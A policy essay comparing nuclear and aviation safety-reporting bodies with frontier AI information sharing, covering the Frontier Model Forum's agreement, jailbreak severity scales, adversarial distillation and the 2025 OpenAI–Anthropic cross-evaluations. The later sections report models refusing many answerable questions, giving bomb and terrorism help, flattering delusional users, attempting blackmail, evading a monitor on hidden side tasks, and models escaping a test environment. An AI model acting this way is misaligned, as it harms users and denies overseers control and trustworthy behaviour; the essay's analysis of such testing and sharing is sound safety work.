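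American nuclear plants have become much more reliable since 1979. INPO reports that the median plant can now produce more than 93 percent of its maximum output, and that radiation doses and workplace accidents are near record lows. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, cites 1998 MIT research that modeled INPO's influence and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. These are partly measures of commercial performance, but they also matter for safety because each emergency shutdown requires the plant's protective systems to work.

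It is much harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* notes that the accident also brought more regulation and stricter enforcement. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, NEI, credits the utilities' own safety culture, the NRC, INPO and the NRC's decision to concentrate on the largest risks. Researchers cannot compare members with non-members because every American operator belongs to INPO. They can compare plants before and after 1979, but INPO and the stricter rules arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate.

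Another weakness of INPO's own examples is that they often describe an adverse trend that reversed after INPO intervened, but might have reversed anyway. In 2004, for instance, the industry began special reviews of generators because emergency shutdowns caused by generator faults had risen from about two a year to about five. With numbers this small, some increases reverse by chance, and INPO tends to intervene when the numbers are high.

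The system also missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant. In 2002 workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity in the reactor's steel lid, although both INPO and the NRC had been inspecting the plant for years. INPO began dedicated reviews for this kind of corrosion in 2003.

Even INPO's recent progress is difficult to judge from outside. INPO wants to halve the number of events that could lead to something serious from the 2021 level. In January 2025 it called this "challenging". A year later Jeff Place, its executive vice president for industry strategy, told Gallier that the industry had beaten its target every year (*Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, 2026). Both may be true, but outsiders would need INPO's confidential event data to tell how much has changed.

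INPO also has critics who think it does too much. Devanney, who writes about nuclear costs, complains that it generates too much paperwork and has no way to weigh safety against cost. Place argues that safety work saves money, because recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Avoiding that expense would justify a lot of paperwork, but the available evidence suggests, and does not prove, that the paperwork prevents shutdowns.

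### One report through NASA's system

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting program in April 1975 but soon decided that NASA should receive the reports instead. FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* explains that this would protect the anonymity of the people who filed reports and so bring in more information. NASA employs aviation researchers but cannot fine pilots or suspend their licenses. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 with FAA funding.

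NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* includes a 2023 example of what the system can do. Aircraft waiting near the Gipper navigation beacon, in airspace managed by Chicago controllers, fly an oval called a holding pattern. The pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for it, so a crew could have turned one way while the controller expected the other.

A pilot who notices something like this fills in a form online or on paper. The top of the form, called the identification strip, has her name and contact details. NASA stamps the report with the date and time, and two analysts read it within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. If they see an immediate hazard, they can send an alert before the full analysis is finished, leaving out anything that would identify the pilot.

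The analysts combine reports about the same event into a single record and choose some records for closer study. They may telephone the reporter to ask what she saw or why she acted as she did, which they couldn't do if reports were anonymous from the start. When they finish, they return the strip to her as proof that she filed, remove her details from NASA's records, and check the coded record before adding it to a public database. They then destroy the original report, so NASA no longer has a name to give to the FAA or a court.

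In the Gipper case, NASA sent the FAA a notice, and an FAA office replied that the charts should be correct by October 5. NASA can only inform whoever has the authority to act, which may be the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer.

The system received roughly 400 reports a month at first. In 2023 NASA received 106,087, or about 8,800 a month. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), from a charter-aviation safety foundation, put the monthly average for early 2025 at 11,000. In April 2026 NASA reported that it generally received more than 10,000 a month, though it received only 8,846 in February, a little over half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots. NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports in all and issued about 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. The other reports still contribute to the database, to research and to a monthly newsletter in which pilots read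 about each other's mistakes.

The number of reports is a poor measure of danger, because people choose whether to file. Intake fell by 39 percent in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, but that does not mean flying became 39 percent safer. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, warns against treating the reports as a valid statistical sample. They are more useful for identifying hazards and understanding why people run into them than for estimating how common those hazards are.

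### Limited protection from penalties

An FAA regulation bars the agency from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and criminal offenses, which fall outside the program. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it will still waive certain penalties for the person who reported it.

Suppose a pilot descends below her assigned altitude and a controller notices. The FAA can investigate using radar records and may formally find that she broke a rule. If she shows that she reported the incident to NASA in time, however, the FAA will not fine her or suspend her license. To qualify, she must meet four conditions:

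- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that she is unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years.
- She filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she learned or should have learned of it.

The waiver gives pilots a reason to describe their own errors promptly, while the exceptions keep them from using it to excuse recklessness. Pilots also report for other reasons, and the pilots' association AOPA wrote in 2018 that about 42 percent of reports had nothing to do with rule violations. Separating NASA from enforcement still matters for the reports that do involve violations. As quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA "recognized that its regulatory and enforcement roles would discourage" people from trusting the program.

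### Pooling airline data through MITRE

Reports to NASA can explain a crew's mistake, but airlines need flight recorder data to learn how often such mistakes happen. In 2007 the FAA and the industry launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS) to combine this data across airlines. The intermediary is MITRE, a nonprofit that runs a research center for the FAA.

Participating airlines provide recorded flight data and reports that employees filed under their company's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). MITRE removes identifying details and analyzes the material alongside radar tracks, weather and other government data. If five airlines each record two or three ground-proximity warnings a month on the same approach to an airport, each might blame its own crews. MITRE can combine the warnings and find that the approach itself takes aircraft too close to a hill.

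Small operators have the most to gain from pooling safety reports. The Air Charter Safety Foundation counted 1,072 Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) reports from 292 members in the first half of 2025. That is an average of fewer than four per member, too few for most of them to find a pattern in their own reports.

Written agreements allow the data to be used only for safety analysis, and a board with members from the FAA and the industry approves studies. An airline can compare its rate of unstable landing approaches, for example, with the pooled rate, but it cannot see a named competitor's rate. The FAA sees pooled results and does not get an airline's records for enforcement. Its regulations also bar it from using data from approved flight-recording programs against an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

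These rules encourage airlines to contribute data but do not ensure that anyone acts on it. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Federal investigators then examined existing records and found that helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other more than 15,000 times between October 2021 and December 2024.

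### How the arrangements compare

| | INPO | NASA's reporting system | ASIAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies information | Utilities, as a duty of membership, and visiting teams | Individual pilots, controllers, mechanics and others, by choice | Airlines, by choice |
| Who sees it | The utility and its insurer see evaluations; all members see general lessons | NASA's analysts see names until they remove them; the public can search the database | MITRE sees airline data; airlines and the FAA see pooled results |
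| What protects the supplier | Confidentiality and a limit on how members use reports | Removal of identity, a bar on use in enforcement and a limited penalty waiver | Removal of identity, pooling and agreements on permitted use |
| What compels action | Peer pressure, insurance costs and possible suspension, with the NRC in the background | Nothing within the system; the FAA and others decide | Nothing within the program; the FAA and airlines decide |

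INPO has only 22 members, so it would have trouble hiding which plant a detailed report concerned. It relies instead on members to keep each other's information confidential. This makes it a closer model for frontier AI developers than NASA's system, because there are also too few developers for anonymity to protect them well. If an intermediary took reports from employees, an individual AI researcher could still remain anonymous among hundreds of colleagues. But her report would probably reveal which company she worked for, and the company might then try to identify her.

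### Conditions that AI companies only partly share

After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, a co-chair of the presidential commission on the disaster said the commission might recommend a body like INPO for the oil industry, but only in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* listed reasons why the INPO model would be hard to transfer. American reactors stood on 66 sites and belonged to 26 utilities, while the oil industry had many more operators, more varied technology and more concern about proprietary techniques. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby, later created the Center for Offshore Safety, which uses outside auditors. INPO, by contrast, does not lobby for nuclear power, because lobbying could undermine its credibility as a judge.

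Frontier developers are as few as the utilities, but in other respects they resemble the oil companies more. One difference from nuclear power is that a lesson from one developer may apply less readily to the next. American utilities run two main types of reactor and buy much of the same equipment, so a faulty transformer at one plant is a useful warning to others. Airlines likewise fly the same models of aircraft into the same airports. A warning about a jailbreak may also be useful to other AI companies, but a detailed fix is less likely to be, because each company trains its own models.

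Rivalry over the product is a greater obstacle to sharing among AI companies. For a long time, most utilities had no competitors in their territories and sold electricity at prices that regulators approved. Some now compete, and INPO excludes power-market data from what members share. The Oil & Gas Journal observed that joint action raises stronger antitrust concerns for oil companies than for regulated utilities. Airlines compete hard over fares, routes and service, but none of them sells a secret safety method. An AI company's method for making a model reliable may be part of what customers pay for.

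New reactor companies show how quickly competition can weaken INPO's model even within nuclear power. They are trying to sell competing designs, and Place told Gallier that INPO was negotiating nondisclosure agreements to get them to talk to it. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government pilot program for new reactors had joined INPO's supplier program. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Many of these companies have not yet built anything, so they have little operating experience to share and may change their minds later. But most have not joined so far, even though they have the same interest in avoiding an accident as the established industry. Frontier AI developers' common interest in avoiding a disaster may not be enough to get them to share information either.

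A strong regulator supports both industries' schemes. The FAA can offer to waive penalties for pilots who report because it can otherwise punish them. The NRC can close a plant that ignores INPO, and it accepts INPO's accreditation of training programs as a way to meet a federal rule. In *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its final report, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) concluded that the offshore industry would not reduce accident risks adequately without effective government oversight, and that government could not do so fully on its own. No American agency licenses frontier AI models as the NRC licenses reactors, and if a company faces no penalty for an AI incident, a government has nothing to waive in return for a report.

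The support can also weaken over time. POGO, a watchdog group, complained in 1996 that the NRC had yet to verify 389 high-priority safety improvements that plant operators claimed to have made. More recently the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has cited the industry's safety culture to justify plans that include fewer inspections. He told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh worked at INPO on loan for more than a year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*. In his argument, he overlooks how much INPO has depended on the NRC's power to act when a utility would not.

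Finally, companies within each industry agree on many of the things they count. Nuclear plants track emergency shutdowns, radiation doses and equipment failures, while airlines track events such as ground-proximity warnings. Even so, Place said that all the plants INPO is responsible for, including those abroad, began reporting the same data only about three years ago. AI companies can count successful jailbreaks or intrusions, but they do not agree on what makes one serious, and their tests differ. If one company reports twice as many failures as another, an intermediary cannot tell whether the first company's models are less safe or its staff looked harder.

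## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

Frontier developers already have their own intermediary, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members fund it through fees, according to its *Our mission* page, and their representatives sit on the operating board that oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organization, the American tax category for business associations, but it has a policy against lobbying.

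The Forum's funding and board are similar to INPO's, but the Forum has described no power like INPO's to inspect or suspend its members. It does choose whom to admit. Applicants must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and must publicly acknowledge the risks these models pose, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page. The founders announced plans for an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds in the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, but the Forum names only the director and the operating board in its later summary of its governance.

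### From the 2023 mandate to the 2025 agreement

The founders asked the Forum to create "trusted, secure mechanisms" for exchanging information about AI safety among companies, governments and other interested parties. The Forum began with briefings on its members' published work. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* cites Anthropic's publication of several jailbreaks and OpenAI's threat intelligence reports as examples. In both cases, the Forum helped notify researchers with similar jobs at the other companies.

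These briefings avoided the main difficulty of confidential sharing because the company had already decided what to make public. The Forum helped by getting the finding to the right people, perhaps early. It has not said whether the other companies heard before publication, but if they did, they had time to test their own models before attackers could read the same material.

Sharing unpublished findings took longer to arrange. For about a year, the Forum worked with its members' technical experts and lawyers to settle what they could share and to set up legal protections. Twenty months after its launch, on March 28, 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement. Only members could take part, which left out the governments and other parties included in the original mandate.

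The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a policy brief from May, names the six companies in the pilot: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meserole (2026) called the arrangement a "side agreement" in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a House subcommittee that June. The phrase suggests that the agreement is separate from the ordinary membership terms, although every member has signed it.

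### Three categories and nine uses

Members may share information that fits one of three categories:

- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (tampering with training data so that a model learns something harmful).
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to frontier models or to manipulate them. A company might describe a hacking group, its route into a network, or technical traces that reveal its presence.
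- Capabilities of concern, which could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's examples are abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to offensive hacking, and to models acting autonomously.

The agreement is for dangers unique to frontier AI, so a company would report a flaw in its office software somewhere else. It also restricts what recipients may do with the information. The brief from the Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses:

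| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve its detection of threats and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Adjust safety training, for example by generating data to close a known gap |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design safety and security tests, including benchmarks and red teaming |
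| Safeguards | Strengthen defenses against known attack methods |
| Safety research | Study responsible development and support independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance development | Revise internal policies, governance and compliance procedures on safety and security |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Detect unusual behavior, unauthorized access and misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

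Several of the permitted uses overlap, and most are explicitly limited to safety and security purposes. They don't include making a product more attractive, but some safety work has that effect. Anthropic explains in a 2026 post about its Claude Fable 5 model that its classifiers (separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests) deliberately block some harmless requests as a "safety margin". Training classifiers on a rival's collection of jailbreaks would be a permitted use, and it might help them separate harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately. The company could then gain commercially by narrowing the margin and refusing fewer paying customers.

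### One jailbreak's route to a rival

If a tester at one member company finds a series of questions that gets its model to write malicious software, the agreement clearly covers the finding, and the company may share it but does not have to. The Forum has published no deadline for sharing a jailbreak and no minimum severity. A company could therefore wait until it had fixed its own model, even if the same questions worked on its rivals' models.

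Outsiders may also find jailbreaks. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting them. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a safety non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. Even so, he says that companies dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetables for fixing it and do not guarantee that they will act. The Forum has not said whether its members pass on jailbreaks that came from outsiders.

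If the company shares the jailbreak, it uses what the Forum describes as legal and technical infrastructure for confidential exchange. The Forum has not explained whether its staff read and check what members send or only run the channel. Staff would have to read the submissions to compare them or to remove sensitive details before a rival saw them. The Forum also has not said whether recipients learn who sent a report, though among six companies, leaving out the name would do little to hide the sender.

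The Forum says it brings together the teams that build technical defenses to receive reports. It is unknown whether every member receives every report, or whether a sender can exclude a member. A company might share more freely if it could exclude a rival it distrusted, but that rival's model would then stay exposed.

The Forum has published the most about what a company may do with the questions it receives. The company may try them on its own model, generate similar examples and train the model to refuse them, or add a filter that catches them. The Forum has not described how anyone would detect a forbidden use or what consequences a company would face for breaking the rules.

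The Forum has not published any duty for recipients to act on a report or to tell the sender what they did. Without follow-up checks like INPO's, a jailbreak could be reported to all five rivals and still work on one of their models a year later, and the sender might never find out. Replies would also show whether a weakness belongs to one model or is common to all of them.

### Security practices and release decisions

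The agreement only partly covers information security, one of the three kinds of knowledge that developers could usefully share. Its categories include attacks but not the internal practices that stop them. If a company caught a job applicant using a false identity to gain access to its models, it could probably share the case as a threat, but the company's general procedure for vetting staff would fit the categories less easily.

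The Forum shares security practices mainly by publishing them. Its *Publications* page lists briefs on basic security practices (July 2024) and security for AI agents (June 2026). *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes safeguards that members use or are researching, and their known limitations. These documents can also help developers outside the Forum. But a company is unlikely to publish an account of how an employee got around its access controls, even though that account might be more useful to its rivals than the general advice.

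Alignment problems are harder to categorize. Deceiving testers could count as a weakness that compromises a model's safety, or as a capability of concern if it helps the model act on its own. But the Forum's examples of weaknesses are mostly ways for people to attack or misuse a model. Members also seem to share some remedies, since the Forum reports that they have exchanged "enhanced safety protocols". A protocol is not a vulnerability, a threat or a dangerous capability, so members may be interpreting the categories broadly or sending fixes along with the flaws they address.

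The agreement does not name release decisions as a category of information. A company may use what it receives to revise its own governance, but the agreement does not expressly provide for telling rivals how that governance works or when it failed. Antitrust law is probably part of the reason, but it would not rule out sharing an account of a past decision with the dates and product details removed. The Forum has published briefs on the frameworks developers use to decide when a model needs more protection, but a framework describes what a company intends to do. Other developers would learn more from knowing whether managers followed their framework when a launch was at stake.

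A serious incident can involve both the categories named in the agreement and internal practices that fall outside them. In the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the models' hacking ability was plainly a capability of concern, and the flaw they used to escape their test environment was arguably a vulnerability. Who approved the test and why nobody stopped it sooner are questions about internal practice, so a report confined to the named categories could leave out the answers.

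### Why the Forum keeps the scope narrow

The Frontier Model Forum argues that a narrow agreement produces usable information because companies know what to send and the specialists who receive it can act on it. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum warns that under a vague mandate, members may send so much low-value material that nobody finds the important parts, or too little because nobody is assigned to receive a particular kind of report.

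The Forum also wants to keep information sharing separate from incident reporting and incident response. If a criminal group uses a jailbreak to write ransomware, the developer first responds by blocking the group's accounts, limiting the damage and working out what happened. It then reports the incident if the event meets a legal threshold. Information sharing gives rival developers the jailbreak and the attackers' methods, ideally before the group tries another model.

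Combining voluntary sharing with mandatory reporting can discourage candor. If telling other companies about a near miss triggered a duty to report it to a regulator, lawyers would have a reason to stop companies from sharing it. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests using voluntary channels for most near misses and early warning signs, and mandatory reports for events above a precise threshold. It adds that reporting deadlines should leave time for analysis, because a company that has to explain an incident within days may give the government a wrong explanation. Two days after publishing the brief, the Forum told a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

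The division of work between NASA and the FAA partly supports this separation. But the FAA has other ways to learn of violations, such as radar records. If governments relied entirely on voluntary reports of near misses at AI companies, they might have no other way to learn of them. The Forum also recommends that the companies with a duty to report help define reportable incidents. These companies know which definitions are workable, but they also benefit from narrow ones.

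The agreement's narrow scope leaves gaps even if it works as intended. Developers outside the Forum don't receive the warnings, although their models may have the same flaws. Members don't get the kind of organizational lessons that INPO's teams bring back from each other's plants. The agreement also doesn't commit members to common standards. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, three of the Forum's founders have been planning a separate body for that.

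Meserole argued in his testimony that governments should improve existing channels rather than create new ones. Many developers already have voluntary links with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, and he thinks building on such relationships would be faster than starting from scratch. He runs one of the existing channels, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the US government's attempt to create a new one gives it some support. The Trump administration proposed an information sharing and analysis center for AI in July 2025. In February 2026 a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said there was no timeline for setting it up, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington national security research institute.

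Meserole also asked for guidance on export-control law, which can restrict giving technical information to foreigners. This could matter to a group that includes Google DeepMind, which is based in London. He wanted the government to clarify when it might have to disclose information that companies had given it voluntarily.

### The results so far

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 16, 2026, says members had shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities and "jailbreak repositories". The latter phrase suggests companies exchanged collections of jailbreaks as well as single examples. A collection is more useful for testing because a defense that blocks one phrasing may miss a slight variation.

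The Forum also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. For example, a request to find flaws in software may come from its owner or from a thief. The resources include sets of test questions and guidance on how models should answer such requests in cybersecurity and biology. Joint work on this subject is sensible because a company that refuses too many requests loses customers to one that refuses fewer. If the companies refuse similar requests, each has less reason to loosen its safeguards to keep customers.

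In February the Forum said that shared information had "supported firms' efforts" to improve safety. In May it made a stronger claim, that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Both accounts are the Forum's own, and neither includes an example of an improvement, a count of reports, the number of companies that contributed or an independent assessment.

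The Forum could easily publish some of this. NASA releases the number of reports it receives, and a yearly total for six companies would reveal little about any one of them. A better measure would be the share of exchanged jailbreaks that still worked on other members' models a month later. Each member could test this privately and give the Forum only the result.

Outside tests give a rough idea of how far good defenses have spread. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. The defenses of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 were each broken for under $300. xAI does not belong to the Forum, but Google helped found it. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard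 consisting only of defenses that some developers already use.

This tests the agreement only indirectly. FAR.AI may have used jailbreaks that no member had shared, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was an older model, already among the leaders at the start of the year. Still, if effective defenses had passed quickly between members, it would be surprising for such a cheap attack to work on one member's model. More likely, companies don't share enough about their defenses, or don't always adopt what they learn from others.

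Members also need to agree on which jailbreaks matter most. On June 30, 2026, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that defeat cybersecurity safeguards, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (CVSS is the standard scoring system for software flaws). Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
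- How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find or obtain it?

Anthropic adds the scores and converts the total into a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets level 0 regardless of the other answers. In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would get level 0 today because every security scanner detects it.

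The scale is a little awkward for private sharing because a jailbreak scores zero on the fourth question if a trusted person keeps it confidential. A dangerous technique could therefore get a lower rating while it circulates only among members. Assessors can raise the final level if they think the calculation understates the risk, but they are not allowed to lower it.

In November the Forum released the first version of its own framework for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that it rates how much capability a jailbreak adds, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy. These criteria are close to Anthropic's. According to Kumari's *Explained*, the framework is meant to provide a common way to measure attempts to get around cybersecurity safeguards and to help developers see which weaknesses need attention. With a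 shared scale, members could agree to share the most severe jailbreaks immediately, and a company would find it harder to dismiss an outsider's report. The framework does not show how much members have shared.

Sharing has been slow to expand beyond the Forum's members. In February the Forum planned a trial with outside companies, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this and exploring exchanges with governments. Meserole named no outside participant in June, and the Forum has not announced one since.

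### Sharing against adversarial distillation

The best-documented case of sharing through the Forum concerns a threat to its members' revenue. In early April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation by Chinese competitors. The story, which Hindustan Times carried as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, relied largely on unnamed sources. OpenAI confirmed taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. FDD's brief describes the three companies as having announced the effort, which overstates how public they were about it.

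Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". Companies do this legitimately to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes adversarial when someone copies another company's model without permission, usually in breach of that company's terms of service. They can do this without stealing the weights, by sending the teacher a large number of difficult questions, saving the answers and training the student to produce similar ones.

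Answers that include the teacher model's reasoning are the most valuable to copiers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from February 2026, explains that developers usually hide a model's full reasoning from users, so copiers look for ways to draw it out. They may ask for every step of a mathematical solution, ask the model to correct an argument they submit, or have it grade other answers and explain the grades in detail. A student or researcher might make any of these requests for legitimate reasons, so copying is difficult to detect from a single conversation.

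Companies can detect copying more easily when they share information. If someone copying AI models spreads their questions across three services, they may look like an ordinary heavy user on each one. By comparing the timing of requests, the wording of prompts and the accounts involved, the companies may recognize a single operation. But the comparison could also harm innocent customers. A university group that ran thousands of difficult questions to test AI models might look like a copier, and could lose access to all three services because of a mistaken warning.

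The Forum makes a real safety argument for treating distillation as a shared threat. A student model can acquire its teacher's abilities without its safeguards. If the student's developer releases the weights, as most Chinese developers do, anyone can run the model without a company watching for misuse. Meserole told Congress that efforts to protect critical infrastructure would be ineffective unless the country also dealt with distillation. But the companies involved had not shown how much of China's progress depended on distillation, so it is hard to say how much of the danger they could prevent by stopping it.

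The companies' commercial motive is equally clear. US officials put the cost to American AI companies at billions of dollars a year in lost profit, according to one person familiar with their findings. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* presents the cooperation mainly as a way to protect the companies' commercial advantage when cheaper Chinese models were reducing their pricing power.

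It is unclear how sharing information about distillation fits the 2025 agreement. Distillation could count as unauthorized access to a model, which would make it a threat, and detecting threats is a permitted use. But the permission covers safety and security purposes, not protecting prices. The companies might answer that stopping someone from copying a model improves security and protects prices at the same time. They might also be sharing under a separate arrangement, since neither they nor the Forum has published the terms.

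Companies have an unusually strong reason to cooperate against distillation, because a company that warns its rivals benefits from their defenses. If Anthropic blocks someone from copying its model and they copy OpenAI's instead, the resulting model can still undercut Anthropic. Reporting distillation is also less embarrassing for a company than reporting that its own safeguard failed, because the blame falls on an outsider.

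Even with these incentives, the exchange remained limited. People familiar with it told Bloomberg that the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed them to share. One reason, FDD suggests, is that fighting distillation may involve large amounts of user data or other information that companies use to set prices. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that the industry's defenses are necessary but insufficient, and calls for government action.

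Sharing that has a commercial motive can still be useful for safety. Nuclear utilities also had a financial reason to cooperate, but they feared a failure within their own group, so they had reason to examine each other's mistakes. With distillation, AI companies have reason to examine a competitor outside the group. Their cooperation shows that they can use the Forum against a shared outside threat, but it is much weaker evidence that a company would tell the others about its own dangerous mistake.

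## OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on August 27. This kind of sharing did not depend on either company admitting a mistake. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) published its own under a similar title. No intermediary collected or edited the findings, although Anthropic thanked Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an outside testing group, for helping to arrange the exercise.

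### Models, access and safeguards

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in June and early July. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company compared the results with those of its own models. The o3 and o4-mini models are *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The Claude models can run with or without this step.

All six models were already on sale. The testers used them through an API, the interface for outside programmers, rather than through the ChatGPT or Claude apps, which can add instructions and filters. Each company also relaxed some of the safety filters that are separate from its models, so that testers could see whether a model itself would refuse a request, such as one for help with a bomb, that a filter might otherwise have blocked. A harmful answer in these tests therefore doesn't prove that an ordinary customer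 could have got the same one.

The companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings. Their access was not quite equal, because OpenAI could quote Claude's step-by-step reasoning but Anthropic had to leave out tests that depended on reading the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it didn't work with the API that Anthropic's tools supported best.

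### What Anthropic found

In Anthropic's largest test, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals questioned the other models, playing the user and inventing the setting from 250 starting prompts. The researchers averaged misuse scores over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations without being told which model was being tested, though a model could reveal its identity in its replies. Because the scores depend heavily on the choice of scenarios, the researchers consider clear differences between models informative, but not the scores themselves.

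GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most worrying on misuse. When the opening instructions encouraged them to comply, a simple request was usually enough to get detailed help with planning terrorist attacks, making improvised bombs and shopping for nuclear materials. Opus 4 sometimes cooperated, but less fully and often only after an elaborate pretext. Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious. In one invented case, GPT-4.1 advised a wealth manager to move the savings of a 68-year-old widow, who had said she was worried about volatility, into leveraged funds and cryptocurrency. This would have raised the firm's fees from about 1 percent of her savings to about 3 percent.

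Bowman and colleagues report that o3, the most cautious model on misuse, refused inappropriately in about 4 percent of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1 percent for Sonnet 4.

Anthropic also tested for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with users or praise for them. Every model except o3 struggled with it to some degree. All six models sometimes encouraged simulated users who seemed delusional, and Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did so most often. Typically the model first suggested that the user seek help, then became supportive after the user ignored the advice for a few turns. Even o3 went along with a simulated cancer patient who believed that an oncologist was poisoning them, and gave advice on gathering evidence.

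In fictional scenarios that gave models a motive and an opportunity for blackmail, o3 attempted it in 9 percent of runs and o4-mini in 1 percent. Anthropic altered the scenarios for these two models, so their figures are not comparable with those for the other models. Anthropic also tested whether models could carry out a harmful task alongside a harmless one without a monitoring model detecting it. The Claude models succeeded more often, mainly because they were more capable in Anthropic's test setup.

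In its summary, Anthropic rates o3 and o4-mini as at least as well aligned overall as its own models. In the body of the report, it is more critical of o4-mini, which it groups with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on misuse. Its praise for o3 is more consistent, and more credible because it comes from a competitor.

### What OpenAI found

OpenAI's most quoted result comes from tests that asked the models for short facts and for details about real people, with web browsing turned off. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's models answered far more, giving more right answers but also many more wrong ones.

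On the short factual questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was roughly the same for o3 and the two Claude models. If half of each model's attempted answers were correct, a model that refused 70 of 100 questions would give 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones, while a model that refused none would give 50 of each. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, thought the right balance was somewhere in between, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*.

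The Claude models declined most of the music questions but still got many of the others wrong. Sonnet 4 declined 81 percent and answered only a quarter of the rest correctly. Opus 4 declined 62 percent and answered half of the rest correctly. OpenAI notes that these questions are almost trivial for current models when they can browse, so the test measures how a model behaves when it can't look anything up.

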